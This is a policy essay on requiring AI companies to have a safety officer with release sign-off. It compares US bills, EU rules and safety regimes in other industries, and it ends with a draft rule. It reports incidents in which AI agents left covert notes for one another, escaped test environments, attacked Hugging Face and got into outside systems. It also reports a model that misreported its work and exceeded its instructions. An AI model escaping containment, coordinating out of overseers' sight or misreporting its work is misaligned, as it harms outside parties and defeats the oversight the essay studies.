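OpenAI already had a board safety committee and Anthropic disclosed one in October, so the accord may have changed little at those companies. The accord allows for the four layers to become law eventually, and by then the companies' own arrangements may have become the standard.

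### Bills in Congress

The main bill in the House is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it does not require a safety officer, a board committee or an internal sign-off. Large developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally, much as California requires. An outside auditor would check every year whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor would also assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework, wording that closely resembles a clause in SB 1047. A company whose safety officer had no influence could therefore get a critical audit report without breaking the law.

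As a second check, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report to both the company and the department at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe in writing what it would do. The verifier would then give a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough, and the company would have to send that opinion to the department within 30 days of receiving the report.

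Of the AI bills and laws described here, this bill comes closest to Britain's Condition 13. The company could reject the advice, but the regulator would learn what the adviser thought of the company's response. The usual process would still be too slow for a dispute about a launch a week away. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or 90 days under a renewable final order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An unfinished test would probably not justify such an order.

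The FRONTIER Act makes the lead auditor and the verifier's lead partner sign their findings, but the company's executives do not have to sign its response. The company would choose its own verifier, which puts some pressure on the verifier to be lenient. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules and the department's power to revoke a verifier's licence are meant to limit this pressure. But victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

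OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company's own proposals for federal law, set out in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, call for common tests, outside assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, but not for any duty on directors or safety officers. Outside audits may appeal partly because they leave a company's chain of command unchanged.

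Anthropic's draft AEGIS bill seems to take the same approach. It would require tests, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and regular outside reviews, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The summary mentions no duty for officers or boards, although Anthropic's own policy has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Senate talks on a separate bill had apparently not produced a public text by early December, so it is too early to tell whether that bill would include such a duty.

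Congress could also affect whether states may require a safety officer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It is debatable whether a state rule on internal sign-off would fall into any of those categories. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline on 19 November that would leave more protective state laws in force. Under that outline, a state could probably require internal sign-off.

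*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the revised version and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when any bill that has not passed must start again. Meanwhile, IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that Illinois's legislature has passed its own frontier AI bill, SB 315, whose main addition to the California and New York model is independent audits.

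### The data protection officer

EU law already requires many AI companies to employ a protected adviser on privacy, though not on AI safety. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection officer at any company whose core business involves regular, large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health records.

The officer reports directly to the company's highest level of management. The company must provide the resources for the job and involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. This is close to board-level authority, but the highest level of management may be the chief executive rather than the outside directors.

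The officer cannot veto a use of personal data. Before starting one that is likely to put people at high risk, the company must write an impact assessment and seek the officer's advice, but it may reject that advice. Guidelines from European regulators recommend recording the reasons, but the regulation does not require this. If the risk remains high despite safeguards, the company must consult the data protection authority before it begins. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to respond, with a possible extension of six, and can prohibit the plan. A company can avoid this step by concluding that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, even if its officer disagrees.

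In 2023, 25 data protection authorities across Europe surveyed how the data protection officer role worked in practice and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the skills they needed, had clearly defined tasks and received no instructions on how to do their work. But the authorities also found organisations that had not appointed an officer when they should have, and officers who had too little time or money, had conflicting duties or did not report regularly to top management. The true picture may be worse, because organisations were describing themselves to their own regulators. The survey did not measure whether officers' advice changed decisions.

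Regulators have fined companies over such conflicts. In 2020, Belgium's authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022, Berlin's authority fined a company €525,000 because its officer was also managing director of two companies whose data processing he was supposed to check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a conflict exists if the officer's other work includes deciding why and how the company uses personal data. The Code's condition for the monitoring executive follows similar reasoning. The Belgian decision was stricter than the Code, which gives a chief risk officer as an example of someone suited to monitoring AI risks.

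The table compares these rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Named officer | Board committee | Approval before release | Record of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable | Executive separate from research and product, with some flexibility | Yes, or another independent body | Company must find the risk acceptable; no officer sign-off | Departures from the framework and key decisions |
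| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | Company describes its own process | No |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Responsible senior staff; senior officer signs compliance statement | No | No sign-off, but a ban on unreasonable risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | No | Company describes its own process | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, only an internal team | Yes, independent | No | No |
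| FRONTIER Act, July version | Under revision | Not required, but auditor assesses senior staff's powers | No | Company describes its own process | Response to verifier's advice goes to regulator |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS bill | Private draft | None reported | None reported | None reported, but a court could block a release | None reported |
| EU data protection officer | In force since 2018 | Yes, protected | No, reports to highest management | No veto; regulator consulted if residual risk is high | Recommended, not required |

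## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and whether AI law should follow them

The table compares the main cases by who can refuse, who can override a refusal, who outside the organisation hears of it, and what happened under pressure.

| Case | Who can refuse | Who can override | Who outside learns of an override | Record under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy submarines | Engineers and the safety office | No procedure; only engineers may grant exceptions | Does not arise | No certified submarine lost, but false steel tests passed for over 30 years |
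| NASA | Technical authorities | More senior managers, up to the administrator | The public did in 2006 | STS-121 flew over two written objections; Starliner came home empty |
| EU medicines | Qualified Person | Nobody | Does not arise | Little public information |
| US medicines | Quality unit | Nobody, lawfully | FDA, if its inspectors find out | Some units lack the authority the law requires |
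| British nuclear sites | Nobody on the safety committee, which only advises | The operator's managers | The regulator, promptly and with reasons | No published count |
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant | The regulator; quality staff could only report | Plant managers, over quality staff | None specified | Regulator let a damaged reactor keep running |
| US banks | Nobody, under the main federal rule | Executives | None specified | Strong risk functions did better in the crisis; compulsory ones made no measurable difference |
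| Boeing since 2019 | Staff doing FAA work, but apparently not the safety officer | FAA managers, over those staff | The FAA was itself involved | A door plug came off in 2024 |
| US military equipment | An official whose rank rises with the risk | The same official, by signing | Users' representatives must agree to the worst risks | Little evidence |
| US civilian agencies | Chief AI officer, by withholding a waiver | Chief AI officer, by granting one | The White House budget office, then the public | Few known waivers, many relabelled systems |
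| OpenAI | Board safety committee | No published procedure | None published | Two formal delays, but no visible role in the July 2026 tests |
| Anthropic | Safety officer and chief executive, though the policy is unclear | Not specified | None specified | No dispute made public |

The Navy has the best record, and European medicines probably come next, although regulators publish little about refused batches. In both, the product cannot be released until someone signs. Both also have a written standard set before any particular delivery was late, and the delivery manager cannot take away the signer's authority to refuse.

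In both, the approver also answers fairly definite questions, such as whether a weld passed its test or a tablet contains the right dose. Refusals are final only where the questions are this clear. When the approver must judge something new, such as a shuttle's foam or a change to a reactor, somebody senior may go ahead despite an objection. An AI release involves both kinds of question, so a single rule on overrides would suit it badly.

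Several cases do not fit this pattern. Naval Reactors dropped its separate safety office and relied on engineers with a veto, so the veto may matter more than the office. Independent approval did not stop the fraud at the Bradken foundry. At Davis-Besse, an outside regulator had the power to shut down the reactor but negotiated instead. American banks that had to give their risk staff direct access to the board became no safer by any measure researchers tried, so this access probably achieves little by itself.

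A dozen cases cannot establish how much safer a sign-off makes an organisation. Most are well known because something went wrong and investigators wrote it up. The Navy also had decades of experience with submarines and a customer that could wait. The cases are more useful for finding how a rule can fail.

A legal duty for AI companies is worth having only if five claims are at least roughly true: commercial pressure distorts release decisions, a separate officer can know enough to judge those decisions, the officer's refusal holds, having to sign an override changes what people do, and companies are unlikely to keep such a rule voluntarily.

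### Commercial pressure on release decisions

Deadlines or costs played a part in most of the bad decisions in the table. The evidence about AI companies is more recent and more disputed. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim.

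Companies can answer that they already have a commercial reason to be careful, because unsafe products lose customers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any law requiring it to. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that Sam Altman described this as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model, since its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old.

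Customers punish only the faults that hurt them. Some may want a model that is unusually good at breaking into other people's networks, and the victims would be outsiders who never chose the product. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason for a check on releases. It is a weaker reason for a check on testing, because the accounts of the Hugging Face incident mostly describe staff who misread the evidence, and nobody has shown that they were rushing to meet a launch date.

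### What a safety officer can know

An officer who depends on other people's reports may know too little to object. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an AI agent in training left a note for other agents in an internal software store, and that by 26 May one had used the store to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the store's crash in July did not know what that team had seen.

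The scale makes this more worrying. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that around 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee who said that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. A safety officer reading weekly summaries would have known as little as everyone else.

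That depends partly on how a company designs the job. If both teams had been required to report to one office, the same people would have received reports of both the May observation and the July crash. The officer would also need technical staff, direct access to logs and the power to order new tests. Otherwise the officer could only check that the research team's paperwork is consistent.

The officer also needs people to speak frankly. In a field study of safety practices, the sociologist Silbey and a colleague found that staff saw a regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle depending on their expertise and authority and on how continuous their relationship with the regulator was. The finding probably also applies to an internal officer. Researchers who meet the officer only in launch week are likely to see the officer as an obstacle and volunteer less information.

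Even a well-informed officer has no agreed measure of how much AI risk is too much. The officer can still judge that evidence is missing and that the launch should wait for it. It is much harder to justify giving that officer the final word on whether a fully tested model is worth its risks.

### Whether a refusal would hold

HBOS dismissed Paul Moore after he warned its directors. The law could prevent a repeat by letting only the board committee dismiss a safety officer, but OpenAI's history suggests that this may not be enough. In 2023 OpenAI's board used the greatest power a board has, dismissing the chief executive, and the dismissal failed after most of the staff threatened to leave. A safety officer who blocked a launch that employees and investors badly wanted could face the same pressure, even with a contract that protected against dismissal.

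A regulator can make a safety officer's refusal harder to overturn. An AI company could be required to tell the regulator why it replaced its safety officer, much as EU medicines manufacturers must report unexpectedly replacing a Qualified Person. The company could still remove an incompetent officer, but it would have to defend the decision to someone with no desire to launch the model.

Capture is harder to prevent, because the company can appoint someone agreeable. Britain requires a regulator's approval for senior bank appointments, and a similar rule for AI safety officers would at least exclude people with no relevant experience. Banning company shares from the officer's pay would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. A fixed term of several years would also help, since an officer who faces reappointment every year has a reason to be accommodating. None of these measures would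 stop officers from gradually adopting their colleagues' views.

The little evidence from AI companies is mildly encouraging. OpenAI's board committee had reviewed the o1 model by September 2024, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. Management apparently did not resist the two delays the committee had formally requested by May 2026. A harder test would be a refusal that made the company lose its lead over a competitor.

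### What a signature changes

The claim that signing for a risk changes behaviour has the least support of the five. No study in any of these industries isolates the effect of signing. Michael Griffin accepted the risk of the STS-121 launch by name and launched anyway, and the US personnel office extended its lapsed computer authorisations with a memo.

Research on corporate compliance gives more reason for doubt. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) reviewed the evidence on ethics codes, training and the other internal programmes that US law rewards with lower penalties. In one study of 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, the great majority said their employer's ethics code had not changed their behaviour. Krawiec found only three large studies of the full programmes that US sentencing guidelines recommend, and none found that the programmes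 deterred lawbreaking.

The most recent of the three studies compared companies' compliance programmes with their violations of workplace safety law. Companies with more of the recommended features had more wilful and repeated violations, the kind that managers are most likely to know about. The study suggested that some companies may have been using the programmes for show. Another possible explanation is that companies with bad safety records set up more programmes in response.

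Krawiec argues that a company can easily imitate the outward signs of a good programme, and that courts struggle to tell a good programme from an imitation afterwards. Later evidence from banks under the Dodd-Frank Act and from FDA inspections of quality units mostly supports this argument.

These findings apply more to appointing an officer than to giving the officer the power to refuse, because a code or a training course, unlike that power, does not stop anything from happening. Refusals are dated, so if a company releases a model the day after one, an inspector can see this in the file without having to judge the company's culture. A company that wanted to comply only for show would therefore try to make sure its officer never refused, so inspectors would also need to look at decisions that changed and safety staff who left.

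One lesson for lawmakers is not to reduce a company's liability for having a safety officer. That reduction is what makes a sham officer worth paying for. Krawiec also warns that honest companies pay for expensive structures they do not need, because going without them looks bad in court.

Signatures can also create scapegoats. In a similar way, regulators for years penalised only one executive over the failure of HBOS. An AI company might give its safety officer two days and half the evidence to review a model, then blame the officer for approving it. An officer who expects this may refuse everything, or add so many caveats that an approval means very little.

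The law can reduce this problem by treating the two signatures differently. The officer should be liable for lying or for knowingly ignoring evidence, but not for an honest judgement that turns out badly. Whoever overrides a refusal has chosen to take the risk and should answer for that choice. The company must remain liable in both cases, because otherwise it will have a reason to find someone to blame.

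The best reason to expect a director's signature to matter is that people outside the company may read the signed statement. A director who knows that a regulator will receive it next week, and that a victim's lawyer may obtain it in three years, will probably ask more questions before signing. A statement that stays in the company's files has much less effect.

### Whether companies would keep the rule anyway

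OpenAI and Anthropic already do more than the law requires, and a company can rewrite voluntary rules within weeks when they turn out to be wrong. A statute that required today's test methods would soon be out of date.

But the companies have also used that freedom to weaken their rules, as Anthropic did in 2026. Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The programme OpenAI announced in November was much narrower, according to the researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

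OpenAI's strongest safeguard, the committee's approval right, came from its agreement with two attorneys general, so it is not purely voluntary. If Anthropic is right that a careful company falls behind careless ones, that is a good argument for a law binding all of them. But a national law would not bind developers abroad, and companies will use this to argue for a weak law.

### Delay and small companies

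Safety work does slow companies down. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter security after the Hugging Face incident had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the monitored models. Employing a safety officer and a small team would cost far less than that, but the launches they held up would cost the company more than employing them.

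A major model appears about every 110 days, so a twelve-day hold to finish a test would take up about a ninth of the interval. This would hurt a developer in close competition, but a law that applied to every large developer would delay its competitors too. Some delays would reduce safety, for example if a company needed approval to fix a dangerous fault in a model already in use. Stopping a model or adding a safeguard should therefore never need sign-off.

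Small companies have a stronger complaint if the rule covers them. A safety office of ten people costing $500,000 each would cost $5 million in total. That is 1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company under the main duties of California's SB 53, which start at $500 million in revenue, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up with $20 million. A revenue threshold alone would miss a new laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Spending on computing power is a better threshold, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also afford a safety officer.

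### Which AI decisions need sign-off

AI companies still have no outside standard like the one for medicines. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could produce a common list of tests, but a regulator would need to approve its standards because the companies would be writing rules for themselves.

AI models also change after approval far more often than submarines do. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* notes that a routine update can alter how a system behaves while the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation. People can also come to rely on a tool for decisions that nobody reviewed. Erpenbach recommends treating material updates and new connections to other systems as events that may reopen approval.

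The officer would soon be overwhelmed if every update needed a full review. A change should need fresh approval if it makes the model noticeably more capable in a dangerous area, gives it new tools or permissions, or weakens a safeguard. The officer should decide borderline cases, to prevent the kind of relabelling seen in US agencies.

The largest difference is that an AI model can cause harm before anyone has decided to release it. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, so a rule about public launches would not have applied to it. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. IBTimes UK reported that California's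 complaint alleges OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued a year earlier, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), that developers would use their most advanced models internally first, and perhaps only internally. They proposed that each company set up a board to oversee internal deployment, supported by a technical team. They also reviewed more than 20 AI laws and bills from the United States and the EU and found that, in most of them, "deploy" could be interpreted to include internal use. Lawmakers may therefore need to add less new language than they expect.

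Booth reported in July that no law governed the security of internal deployments. The California and New York laws require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack.

A rule on internal deployment would still not have covered the attack, because the models were being tested and staff were not yet using them for work. The most dangerous tests need their own approval. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it makes containment more important. OpenAI now says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

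The officer's time limits how widely the rule can apply. If the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI has reported to California all fell within a year, approving a restart after each would mean one or two decisions a week. A safety office could manage that, but a committee of part-time directors could not. The officer should therefore decide on restarts, and the directors should be involved only when management wants to overrule a refusal.

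### Licensing, outside audit and liability

Governments could instead license models, as they do medicines, and decide for themselves whether each may be released. A licensing authority would not depend on the company for its budget or its staff's jobs, and it could set the missing standard. But it would need many expert staff, and Davis-Besse shows the danger of a regulator relying on the company for its facts.

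The US government has so far intervened case by case. In May 2026 President Trump scrapped an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models on the day he was due to sign it, CIO Dive reported. A month later his administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 trusted partners and ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, then lifted the restrictions, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Admits AI Model Went Rogue in 'Unprecedented Cyber Incident'*. So companies already face something like licensing, but have no standard to plan around. A proper licensing system would be fairer, but it would take years to build and would still need someone inside each company to provide honest information.

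Outside auditors are available now. OpenAI's November programme brings in four research organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to check whether models could secretly work against the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who runs another safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

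The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had a more serious limit. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period began on the day the tests resumed, so it left out all the earlier warnings. Ziosi and colleagues describe the general problem that developers often choose the auditor, pay for the work, decide what it covers, and can sometimes block publication. They list remedies including shared funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish criticism. Even with all of these, an auditor can only report that a sign-off was a sham, and someone else would have to stop the release.

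Liability works differently. It makes companies pay for the harm they cause and leaves them to decide how to prevent it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if the whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. If experts came to regard safety sign-off as reasonable practice, an AI company without it could lose a negligence case even if no statute required sign-off.

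The main limit is that liability applies after the harm, and a disaster could cost more than any company owns. Kierans and colleagues note that US law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance it can obtain, which does not limit the size of an accident. Penalties for smaller incidents may be too low to matter. California is seeking $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of OpenAI's reported losses of control as one violation, each defendant would pay about $200,000. But a court could count violations very differently, and OpenAI could lose far more if it had to give up its profits from the conduct.

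Liability and sign-off can also conflict. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer its staff not to write down their objections, so the law has to require them to. Once the record exists, liability and sign-off support each other, because a signed override is strong evidence of what the company knew.

Of these options, only licensing and sign-off can stop a model before it does harm, and sign-off could begin much sooner. Sign-off is also the least independent option, since the officer works for the company. The law should require a narrow form of sign-off that gives a regulator early notice of every override, in addition to audits and liability. The case for this requirement rests mainly on the notice and the requirement to wait, because there is little evidence that a signature alone improves decisions.

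### A draft rule

A rule along these lines could read:

> A covered developer must employ a safety officer who reports to an independent board committee. Only the committee may dismiss the officer, and it must give the regulator its reasons. The developer needs the officer's written approval before it releases or materially changes a frontier model, puts one into internal use, tests one with reduced safeguards, or resumes tests after a containment failure. The officer decides whether a decision needs approval. If the officer refuses, only the committee may override the refusal, and its chair must sign a statement of the residual risk, the officer's objection and the reasons for proceeding. The developer must send this statement to the regulator five working days before proceeding. Nobody may override a refusal based on an unfinished required test, and only the regulator may shorten the list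 of required tests. Nobody needs approval to stop a test, withdraw a model or add a safeguard.

Section 4 takes its duty to notify from the rules for British nuclear sites and adds a waiting period, which those rules lack. Section 5 is based on medicines regulation. Under it, the launch in the earlier example would wait for the network-attack test unless the regulator agreed to drop the test. One drawback is that companies may hesitate to add tests to a list they cannot shorten without the regulator's agreement.

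The draft also depends on a regulator that can understand a technical objection within a week. The EU's AI Office might manage this with enough staff. The United States has no federal body with that job, although the FRONTIER Act would give the Department of Commerce a similar one.

### The draft applied to three decisions

Two officials refused to approve the STS-121 shuttle launch in 2006 but said they would not appeal. Under the draft, their refusal would still have blocked the launch unless it was overridden. The draft bars executives from overriding a refusal, so NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, could not have done it. NASA has no board, so an outside panel would have had to decide, and it would probably have known less about foam than Griffin, an aerospace engineer. The panel might well have approved the launch too, since there was a serious argument that the crew could shelter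 in the space station. But the rule would have put the reasons for launching next to the objections. The review would probably not have delayed the launch, because the dispute came in June and Discovery flew in July.

The rule would have made little difference to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because management did not want to release the model. Staff could have withdrawn it before asking for approval, so there might not even have been a refusal on file. The rule would have mattered if management had wanted to release the model. Astra misreported its work and exceeded its instructions, and neither fault is among the dangerous capabilities for which OpenAI's main safety framework sets thresholds. An officer who could enforce only those thresholds would have had to approve the model. The draft does not limit the grounds for refusal, so the officer could have objected, and the directors would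 have had to explain to a regulator why they disagreed.

The restart of testing before the Hugging Face attack shows a fault in the draft. After the software store crashed on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident, closed one known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which also happened to erase the agents' message board. Staff then resumed the tests, apparently believing they had dealt with a technical problem. Section 2 would have required approval only after a "containment failure", and staff did not know one had occurred.

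The officer would at least have known about the tests, because running them with reduced safeguards would have needed approval. That approval could have required working monitors and a report of anything unusual. But the draft's wording should not depend on staff correctly diagnosing what went wrong. If it said "after any security incident involving a model's test environment", the record that OpenAI opened on 5 July would have been enough to require approval. The officer would then have had to ask why the store had crashed. The team that had seen the messages in May might have supplied the answer before 10 July, when the agents found the Hugging Face passwords.
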